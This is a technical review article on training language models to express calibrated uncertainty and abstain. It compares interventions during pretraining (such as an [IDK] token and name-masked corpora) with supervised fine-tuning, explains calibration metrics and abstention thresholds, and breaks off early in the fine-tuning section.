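# When to Train Language Models to Express Uncertainty and Abstain: During Pretraining or After Alignment

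## Training stages, calibration and abstention

A language model will answer almost any question, including questions on which it has no reliable information. It can warn the reader by stating its confidence, as a percentage or with a word such as "probably", or by abstaining, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be known. Developers can train both behaviours at several stages, and researchers disagree about which stage is best. Much of the disagreement concerns how each stage affects the probabilities that a model assigns to its own outputs.

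### What each stage optimizes

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a very large text corpus. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x from the corpus. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident errors are penalized heavily. This loss is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one. That is the usual explanation for the good calibration of base models (models that have finished pretraining and had no fine-tuning). The loss doesn't depend on whether a text is true, so training raises the probability of false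 sentences in the corpus as well as true ones. "I don't know" becomes a likely continuation only in the kinds of context where people wrote it.

In continued pretraining, developers train a base model further with this same loss on a new or selected corpus, before any fine-tuning. When the corpus is selected, the stage is also called mid-training. To teach abstention at this stage, developers have to include examples of it in the text or add a term to the loss.

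Post-training includes all training after pretraining and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the model on example prompts with desired responses, raising the probability of those responses. The objective is still likelihood, which is why *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) treats SFT as maximum-likelihood training and distinguishes it from the reward-driven methods that follow. An SFT dataset typically pairs each prompt with one approved response, whereas a pretraining corpus contains many continuations of similar passages in roughly their natural proportions.

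Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Both objectives reward a confident tone if the judges prefer one, and neither compares the model's probabilities with how often its answers are right.

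Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the judgment with a test, such as whether a number matches the known solution or a program passes its unit tests. The model samples answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. A right answer commonly earns 1 and everything else earns 0. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) adds "I don't know" as an option that earns 0, while a correct number earns 1 and a wrong or unparseable answer receives a deduction. The size of the deduction determines how unsure the model must be for "I don't know" to earn more on average than an answer.

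A few developers publish a checkpoint from each training stage, so researchers can compare them and tie a change in behaviour to a stage. With most commercial models, outsiders see only the final version. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses checkpoints from four open recipes (OLMo 3 7B Instruct, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), taken after SFT, after preference optimization and at release.

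### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to trust.

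The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence, and gets 60% right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 for the 90% group and zero for the 60% group, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

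The ECE depends on how one groups the answers into bins. If the same model had been right 75% of the time in both halves, each half would have a gap of 0.15, and the ECE would be 0.15. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins, so small differences between published ECE values deserve some suspicion.

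Discrimination is distinct from calibration and describes how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The model in the worked case scores 0.5 because its 90% answers are right no more often than its 60% answers. If it reported 60% on every question, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it reports 99% confidence on each of 60 right answers and 95% on each of 40 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 37 percentage points.

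The two failures call for different remedies. Anyone with some labelled answers can fix the 99-and-95 model by remapping its numbers, so that 95% is read as "almost certainly wrong". Remapping can't fix a model that reports 60% on everything, because its reports don't separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE alone cannot distinguish these failures; *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) notes that ECE "completely fails to capture" discriminative power and reports a ranking measure alongside it.

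The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it reflects both qualities. In the worked case it is 0.285, compared with 0.24 for a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and zero for one that reports 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which makes it a safer target for training.

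### Three places to read confidence

Researchers have to extract a number for a language model's confidence, and they commonly use one of three sources.

*Token probabilities* come with every output. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probability of the letter A, B, C or D directly. Free text is harder because long answers tend to have lower products than short ones, so researchers often normalize for length. In a variant called P(True), which Moon uses, researchers show a model its own earlier answer in a fresh conversation, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the option letter that stands for yes.

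*Agreement among sampled answers* requires asking the model the same question several times. For open-ended questions, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes clustering the answers that mean the same thing and using the selected cluster's share of the samples as the confidence. If seven of ten samples name Canberra, in whatever wording, the confidence is 0.7. The method takes several times as much computation as a single answer, but it avoids a weakness of token probabilities, which are split among the different ways of phrasing the same answer.

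*Confidence stated in words*, or verbalized confidence, is what a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Users can see it without special access to the model. The statement is made of tokens like any other output, so a model can write "I am 60% sure" and assign those words a probability of 0.99.

Training a model to improve one measure of its confidence need not improve another, because a training signal acts on the outputs it scores. The pretraining loss fits token probabilities to the corpus, which contains no record of how often this model is right when it writes "80%". Fine-tuning on well-chosen percentages changes the percentages the model writes, but can leave its distribution over answers largely unchanged. Improving one measure may also improve another, but researchers have to test both to show it.

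*Just Ask for Calibration* tested chat models from 2023 and found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers had rescaled the latter. ChatGPT showed a similar pattern. A researcher who looked only at token probabilities would have judged those models to be less well calibrated than their stated probabilities were. Researchers who claim that a method "improves calibration" therefore need to specify whether they mean stated or token probabilities.

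### When abstaining pays

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, from a flat "I don't know" to an answer that expresses doubt. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the query may be unanswerable, for instance because it is ambiguous or asks for something no one could know; the model may lack the knowledge; or an answer may conflict with human values, as with a request for dangerous instructions. The dispute over when to train models to abstain concerns the first two grounds, because refusing a harmful request depends on what the model ought to say, and the model may be certain of an answer it should withhold.

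A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it is useless. Evaluations of abstention therefore need a second measure alongside the error rate, such as coverage (the share of questions a model answers) or over-abstention (how often it declines questions it would have answered correctly).

How unsure should a model be before it declines? Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −L and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

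p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

This is positive exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Below that threshold, the model does better by abstaining. The following values show how the penalty changes whether the model should give an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score at p = 0.7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 | answer |
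| 1 | 50% | 0.4 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 | abstain |

The rule is older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a general form, in which the threshold depends on the ratio (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) ÷ (cost of being wrong − cost of being right). If rejecting costs 0, being right costs −1 and being wrong costs L, the ratio is 1/(1 + L). This is the largest chance of error worth accepting, so the chance of being right must be at least L/(1 + L). *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects the same rule to current proposals for testing language models. It also notes that when only two answers are possible and their probabilities are known, a threshold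 below one half never calls for abstention, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

The first row of the table, where errors carry no penalty, describes most existing tests. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes, because any chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the rule above solved for the penalty. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Other papers use different scales. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining scores 0. Moon's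 prompts give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Under all three schemes, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds t.

The derivation takes p as given, but in practice a model has to estimate it. Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring rule used in training supplies an incentive but "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success." The model must also apply the threshold to its estimate. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by stating penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt and asking models for both a decision and their confidence. The models rarely abstained, and their abstention rate barely changed with the penalty, even when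 their stated confidence called for abstaining.

The researchers then applied the L/(1 + L) rule to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the model to decide when to abstain. They tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, at penalties of 10 and above. Average scores rose for all ten models, which suggests that the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not acted on. But it was poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85, and every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering.

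Models can also abstain often without abstaining for the right reason. In Moon's experiments, the wording of the option to abstain affected abstention much more than the stakes did. Across twelve checkpoints of 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

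Training with a penalty for wrong answers can also make a model abstain indiscriminately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, when the penalty was set so that answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 90% accuracy, the model abstained on at least 99% of held-out problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before reinforcement learning. When the penalty was a quarter of the break-even value, the model continued to answer nearly every problem. It had learned a general policy of answering or abstaining, with little regard to the individual problem. A rise in "I don't know" responses is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot.

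### The GPT-4 charts and the gap in pretraining

The argument about timing grew out of a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007. After reinforcement learning with PPO, it was 0.074. Kalai and colleagues connect this increase with the move from a cross-entropy objective to reward.

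Many later papers start from these charts, but the charts support less than people sometimes conclude from them. They cover one model, one benchmark and one measure of confidence, the token probabilities of answer letters. They also compare the model only before and after a process with several steps, so they cannot show which step harmed calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) traced most of the harm in smaller open models to instruction tuning, a form of SFT, and found that RLHF added no significant further harm. Moon's more recent checkpoints suggest that preference optimization matters too, since overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 0.093 higher after it than after SFT. These studies used different models and measures, and Moon's comparison between stages is observational.

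Developers have largely stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none. The GPT-4 figures are old, but they remain the best-known measurement of a leading commercial model's calibration before and after post-training.

If pretraining leaves a model with good probabilities, it seems natural to ask whether abstention could begin there as well. When Wen and colleagues sorted the literature by training stage, they found many studies of SFT and preference optimization and no existing research on abstention in pretraining. The survey's journal version, *Know Your Limits*, followed in 2025 in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Its authors put forward several ways of filling the gap:

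- Examine existing corpora to learn how the amount and distribution of text containing refusals affects a model's ability to abstain.
- Add information about the source of a text in later pretraining, including its domain and the reasons to abstain.
- Arrange the material as a curriculum, with simple cases for abstaining early and finer distinctions later.
- Combine next-word prediction with a second loss term that balances producing text against abstaining.
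- Use regularization, an extra pressure during training, to favour abstention when the model's predictions are uncertain.

Most of these would apply late in pretraining, close to what developers now call continued pretraining or mid-training. The survey proposes them as research directions and reports no experiments on them. The results it cites for later stages are mixed. SFT on examples of abstention made models abstain more, but they also declined questions they could have answered. Preference optimization sometimes reduced this excess.

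Researchers give four answers to when models should be trained to express uncertainty and abstain. Some would begin during pretraining or continued pretraining, while the model is still acquiring its knowledge. Others would wait for supervised fine-tuning, when developers can test which questions a model gets wrong and teach it to decline those. A third group would use reinforcement learning, with a reward that scores admitting uncertainty above a wrong guess. A fourth would restore calibration after alignment.

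## The case for starting during pretraining

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, and it may become overconfident at the same time. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, so they could control which people appeared in the training data. Without information about a person, a model can do no better than predict each birthplace or employer according to how common it is overall. The models learned these overall frequencies first. When they later began to recall facts about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who appeared in none of the biographies. They were still less confident about these people than about those in the biographies, so their confidence gave some indication of whether a person had appeared in training.

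Starting in pretraining could let developers address the habit of guessing while it is forming, instead of correcting it afterwards. Fine-tuning is also a risky time to change what a model knows. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new people, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the original biographies only partly prevented this. The result supports early training only indirectly, because teaching a model to say "I don't know" need not involve teaching it new facts.

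Pretraining also offers far more material for teaching abstention. In fine-tuning, developers normally need questions with known answers so that they can find the ones a model gets wrong. In pretraining, the right answer at every position is the next token in the text, so a billion tokens provide a billion checks on the model's predictions without human labelling. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) adds that a model trained this way can already express uncertainty when fine-tuning begins, so later stages can build on that ability. Some researchers make a similar argument for putting alignment data into pretraining.

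Kalai and colleagues prove that the simplest approach, adding "I don't know" to the training text, does not remove a base model's errors. The main proposals instead change the loss or take facts out of the corpus.

### The [IDK] token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues add a new token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) starts out random, so the token has no meaning at first. They give it meaning during training by changing the target that the model learns to predict.

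In ordinary pretraining, the target puts a probability of 1 on the token that actually comes next, called the gold token. The new method keeps this target whenever the gold token is already the model's most likely prediction. When some other token is more likely, the method moves part of the target to [IDK]. The part it moves is the uncertainty factor, λ:

λ = ½ × (1 − p(gold token) ÷ p(most likely token))

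Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and λ is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. The target becomes 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for [IDK], and the loss is

−0.7 log p(France) − 0.3 log p([IDK]).

With a cross-entropy loss, each training step changes a token's score in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability. For "Germany" this difference is −0.5, as in ordinary training. For [IDK], whose probability starts near zero, it is about +0.3. For "France" it is +0.5, compared with +0.8 in ordinary training. The model therefore learns to express doubt and learns the fact in the same step, but it learns the fact more slowly.

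The factor of ½ caps [IDK]'s share of the target at half, however unlikely the gold token is, so [IDK] is never a better prediction than the truth for any single piece of text. The model can still learn to abstain, because the gold token differs from one text to another while [IDK] is always the same token. For example, if the model can't tell apart ten sentences that each end in a different name, and λ averages 0.4 across them, each name has an average target of 0.06 and [IDK] has 0.4, so [IDK] becomes the best prediction.

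The last component is a penalty for needless use of [IDK]. When the gold token is already the most likely one, the method adds −log(1 − p([IDK])) to the ordinary loss. This adds 0.01 if the model gives [IDK] a probability of 0.01, and 0.69 if it gives 0.5. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. Using a constant λ instead of one that varies with the prediction caused more abstentions on questions that the original model had answered correctly.

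### Results on Mistral-7B

The largest test used the open model Mistral-7B. Cohen and colleagues continued pretraining it on about 1 billion tokens from The Pile, a public text corpus. They give two reasons for not starting from scratch. Training a competitive model that way would have cost too much, and an existing model already makes the roughly calibrated predictions that the method needs to calculate λ. The second reason counts against using the method from the first step of pretraining, when a model's predictions are close to random.

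The evaluation used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure, with the questions rewritten as sentences to complete. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The comparison methods don't change the model's weights, and decide whether to accept its answer after it has given one.

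| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always answers | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Threshold on first token's probability | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| P(True) | 58.8 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| [IDK] training | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

The researchers describe the loss of recall as small. That is true of TriviaQA, where wrong answers fell from 48 to about 20 per hundred questions and right answers didn't fall. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from about 65 to 6 per hundred, but right answers also fell, from 35.5 to 20.5. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the trained model scores higher on PopQA whenever a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point.

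Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss barely changed accuracy, so the improvement came from the new objective, not the extra training.

[IDK] training has only a narrow lead over semantic entropy, a method that relies on agreement among answers sampled from the original model. Here, semantic entropy accepted an answer only if more than half of the samples shared its meaning. On F1, which combines precision and recall, [IDK] training was ahead by 1.2 points on TriviaQA, 1.0 on PopQA, and between 0.3 and 1.7 on three sets of fact-completion questions from the LAMA benchmark. Its largest advantage in the comparison was nine points in precision on PopQA. Most of the benefit was thus available from the original model without further training, but this required sampling several answers to every question, while a model with an [IDK] token needs only one.

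The trained Mistral model also kept many of the original model's errors. The researchers read 200 responses that lacked the correct answer. In 68.5% of them, the trained model gave the same wrong answer as the original, and in 9% the original had been right. Another 16% were abstentions in ordinary words, such as "unknown" or "mystery", even though the objective rewarded only the special token.

In the Pythia family of open models, recall and F1 rose steadily with the number of parameters, but recall collapsed in the two smallest models, which have 70 million and 160 million parameters. At the worst point in training, the 160-million-parameter model made no correct predictions. The collapse seems to have happened because the initial probability of [IDK] in these models was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the resulting updates enormous. The researchers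 suspect that a better starting value for the token would prevent this, so the collapse is poor evidence that small models can't learn to abstain.

### Pretraining without names

A second approach deliberately keeps the model from learning most facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used software to find the names in a corpus and replaced them with placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in" might become "PERSON74 was born in". A repeated name keeps its placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still follow who did what, but it has little opportunity to attach facts to real names. Dates and numbers stay in the text, as do the roughly 13% of names that the software missed.

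Unlike in the [IDK] experiments, the researchers trained every model from scratch. For each architecture, they trained a standard model on the original text and a "knowledgeless" model on the altered text, with the same amount of data and the same settings. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and the corpora between 2.5 and 20 billion tokens. Because such models are weak by current standards, the researchers fine-tuned each one on every benchmark before testing it. The knowledgeless models received questions and passages with placeholders for names, and software put the names back into their answers.

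These are the results with 20 billion tokens. The calibration figures are for questions that came with a relevant passage. "Retrieved passages" means that a search system supplied text from Wikipedia, which might not contain the answer, and "closed book" means that the model was given no text beyond the question.

| Measure | Standard | Knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.076 |
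| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.768 | 0.806 |
| Natural Questions with retrieved passages: score | 37.2 | 47.1 |
| Natural Questions with retrieved passages: abstentions | 12% | 21% |
| LAMA, closed book: accuracy | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, closed book: accuracy | 27.5 | 1.9 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved at every corpus size. Cruder changes to the text had much less effect. With 10 billion tokens, the standard model's ECE was 0.115. Masking random tokens reduced it to 0.109, swapping names for others of the same type reduced it to 0.104, and using placeholders reduced it to 0.083.

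Cohen and colleagues also tested whether later training can build on an early start. They fine-tuned knowledgeless and standard models on half of a dataset, collected their mistakes on the other half, relabelled those mistakes "I don't know the answer", and fine-tuned again. Average precision on LAMA was 73.6 for the knowledgeless models and 52.7 for the standard ones, and the knowledgeless models also had slightly higher recall. (The paper's text and table give different F1 averages, but both show a lead of about six points.) Most of this precision advantage existed before the abstention training, since with only a confidence threshold, precision was already 59.0 for the knowledgeless models and 41.6 for the standard ones.

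The near-total loss of closed-book recall limits what these results can show. A standard model has to separate the facts it can recall reliably from those it can't, but a knowledgeless model can recall hardly any, so its confidence mainly reflects whether the passage it is given contains the answer. That is useful in a system that always searches before it answers, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of identifying where a model's knowledge ends. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unclear what would happen with trillions of tokens of pretraining.

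One of their side experiments compares starting points directly. They continued training a standard pretrained model on text with placeholders, and its average accuracy on questions with context rose from 43.1 to 46.8. That is about three quarters of the gain from training on placeholders from the beginning, which reached 48.1. The model also kept most of its knowledge, with closed-book accuracy falling from 34.1 to 28.5, compared with 2.9 for the model trained on placeholders from scratch. The experiment didn't cover calibration or abstention, so it is unknown whether they would follow the same pattern.

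### Correcting false beliefs instead

Some researchers who want to intervene early think abstention is the wrong thing to teach. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that training a model to say "I don't know" hides its false beliefs without correcting them. They attribute factual errors to uneven coverage in the corpus, which leads a model to assign a high probability to a falsehood and a low one to the truth. For example, if the corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue shoes, a model may learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand.

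Their remedy is to make false answers less likely while training the model on correct ones. They first ask a model many questions of the same type and collect the wrong answers to which it most often assigns high probability. They pair each question's correct answer with five of these and apply DPO, with the correct answer as the preferred response. DPO can meet its objective by making the wrong answer less likely while the correct one stays improbable, so they add the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer. On PopQA, the base model Qwen3-4B scored 13.1%. DPO alone reduced that to 9.7%, the next-token loss alone raised it to 30.0%, and the combination raised it to 37.7%.

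Despite its name, PretrainRL operates in continued pretraining. It needs a list of questions with correct answers, so it loses the main advantage of [IDK] training. The models were tested on the same question sets they trained on, and the paper describes no held-out questions, so the gains mostly reflect how well the models memorized those facts. Even after this training, Qwen3-4B was wrong on about 62% of PopQA, and it had learned nothing about when to decline. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

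Liu and colleagues say that knowledge becomes rigid after post-training, but their evidence on timing is weaker than their argument. They applied the same procedure to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. The base model gained only about two percentage points more than the instruction-tuned model, both on PopQA (24.6 versus 22.5) and on a second set of questions (25.6 versus 23.5).

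Correcting facts and teaching abstention can work together. No corpus covers everything people ask about, so even a model that has learned fewer falsehoods needs a way to abstain.

### Errors that come from ambiguity

The [IDK] objective treats a wrong top prediction as a sign of ignorance, but in ordinary prose it often isn't. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) give the example of Vänern, a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and no amount of knowledge would reveal which one the writer chose. The researchers say most free text is like the second example.

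This affects the [IDK] objective even when a model's predictions are perfect. Suppose three continuations are all valid and occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. When the text contains the first continuation, λ is 0. With the second it is ½ × (1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.5) = 0.2, and with the third it is 0.3, as in the Paris example. On average, 12% of the target goes to [IDK]. The penalty counteracts this, but only in the half of cases where the first continuation appears.

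The researchers' own results suggest that this matters. When they tested the trained Mistral model on summarization, they had it ignore the [IDK] token because the token was so likely to appear in longer text. The summaries were then only slightly worse than the original model's. The trivia tests can't detect the problem because each question has a definite answer.

Models also keep making errors on ambiguous text for longer. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) analysed the final layer of a language model mathematically and found that a context with k equally likely continuations takes about k times as much of the model's capacity to store as a context with one. Early in training, the model also learns it at about 1/k of the speed. Experiments on synthetic data and with real language models showed the same pattern. If this pattern holds,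 a signal taken from all token errors would overrepresent ambiguous passages, especially near the start of pretraining.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be ill-posed for some tokens and suggest applying it only to selected ones, such as names. A more general filter could draw on the work of Ahdritz and colleagues, who looked for tokens on which a small model was unsure and a much larger one was confident, and treated these as gaps in the small model's knowledge. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find such tokens using only the small model. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia and above 0.8 when moved to other material, such as computer code. Those figures come from an easier version of the task that leaves out borderline tokens, and the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge. Still, the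 result suggests that developers could restrict [IDK] training to tokens where the model lacks knowledge.

*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) found that a token's loss is a good proxy for missing knowledge. But it studied post-training, where the text is narrower, and training only on the high-loss tokens caused overfitting. Ahdritz and colleagues found that small and large models tend to be unsure about the same tokens, which suggests that much of the uncertainty in general text comes from ambiguity.

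### Labels that go stale

A model that can't answer a question correctly early in pretraining may be able to by the end. If developers train it to abstain on that question too soon, it may keep abstaining even after it has learned the answer.

In the biography experiments of Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, models learned the overall frequencies and then went through a long plateau in which they knew almost nothing about any individual. The plateau's length grew nearly in proportion to the number of people in the data. An accurate record of a model's knowledge during the plateau would mark every personal fact as unknown, so abstention training at that stage could teach only a blanket refusal.

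A model's knowledge continues to change as pretraining proceeds. *LMEnt* (2025) introduced a set of models trained on Wikipedia, with an index of the people, places and things mentioned in each passage. It tested a 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA after every 20,000 training steps. The model learned some facts and forgot others in every interval, and the largest share of learning came in the last one. It even forgot some facts that had appeared in more than a thousand passages. By contrast, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that much of the factual knowledge in OLMo, another open model, was present in early checkpoints, particularly for facts that occur often in the corpus. Uncertainty labels assigned early in pretraining are therefore safer for common facts than for rare ones, but models most need to abstain on rare facts.

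How much harm this does depends on how developers produce the labels. A fixed set of "I don't know" examples, written into the corpus in advance, becomes outdated as the model learns. The [IDK] method recalculates λ from the model's current predictions each time a token appears, so its labels are current when used, but the tendency to abstain that they teach can become outdated. Once the gold token becomes the most likely prediction, the penalty starts to reverse that tendency, but there are few chances for correction if a fact appears only three or four times in the corpus. The method also weakens the training signal towards the gold token by as much as half for exactly the tokens that the model has yet to learn. This is a minor drawback in a short stage at the end of pretraining but potentially a larger one over a whole run. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues leave the interaction with new knowledge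 to future work.

Another possibility is to base the labels on the corpus instead of the model's errors. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, built an honesty benchmark around Pythia, whose pretraining data is public, so that the evaluation accounts for what the model was trained on. They also used that data to help the model answer honestly, without changing the pretraining objective. A record of what the corpus contains doesn't become outdated, but the forgetting reported in *LMEnt* shows that it is an imperfect guide to what a model retains.

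These considerations favour starting at the end of pretraining rather than the beginning. By then the model has most of its knowledge, its probabilities are informative, and the text still provides labels without human annotation.

### The cost of experiments

A pretraining run is far more expensive to repeat than a fine-tuning experiment, which a researcher can run many times with different data. A mistake in the pretraining objective also may not show until the run is over. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues list cost as a limitation even of their billion-token method, which they consider beyond the usual resources of an academic laboratory when the model is sufficiently large. Commercial developers also face the risk that a loss function that slows learning or fills long answers with [IDK] tokens would damage the model on which every later stage depends.

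The cost also explains why there is so little evidence from models trained from the first step to abstain. Apart from the knowledgeless models, which learn abstention only in fine-tuning, the main recent example seems to be a very small experiment in *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN* (Kanber, 2025), which trained a simple network with 64 hidden units to match 40 inputs with their outputs. Half of the pairs appeared 100 times in the training data and the rest appeared once. The data also included corrupted inputs, for which the right output was a special ABSTAIN token. On 20 inputs the network had never seen, confident wrong answers fell from 95% to zero.

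The network also abstained on 45% of the pairs it had seen once. By the usual definition this is over-abstention, because the same network without the ABSTAIN token had answered all of those pairs correctly, though Kanber calls it appropriate uncertainty. Kanber then fine-tuned a small version of BERT, an older language model, in the same way to answer questions about a given passage. With 10% of the training passages corrupted, it abstained on 89% of nonsense questions, and its accuracy on real ones fell from 57.8% to 55.0%. Nonsense questions are easier for a model to detect than well-formed questions about obscure people that it can't answer.

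## The case for supervised fine-tuning on what the model does not know

Labels for what a model knows can go out of date while pretraining continues, so an obvious alternative is to wait until pretraining ends. The base model's knowledge then stays fixed as long as its weights don't change. Developers can ask it thousands of questions, find the ones it gets wrong, and use SFT to teach it to answer those with "I don't know." The labels then describe the model as it is when SFT begins.

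This fine-tuning also takes little data and computing time. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used only 8,000 training questions. Kusuma and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with a well-known version of the method in about an hour on four A100 graphics processors. If the fine-tuned model abstains too much or too little, a developer can change the labels and try again the same day.

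The argument's premise is that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them how to use it. Experiments on fine-tuning with new facts support this view and show why ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess.

### Why new facts encourage invention

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model hadn't learned in pretraining. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, the number of false answers it gave to other questions rose linearly.

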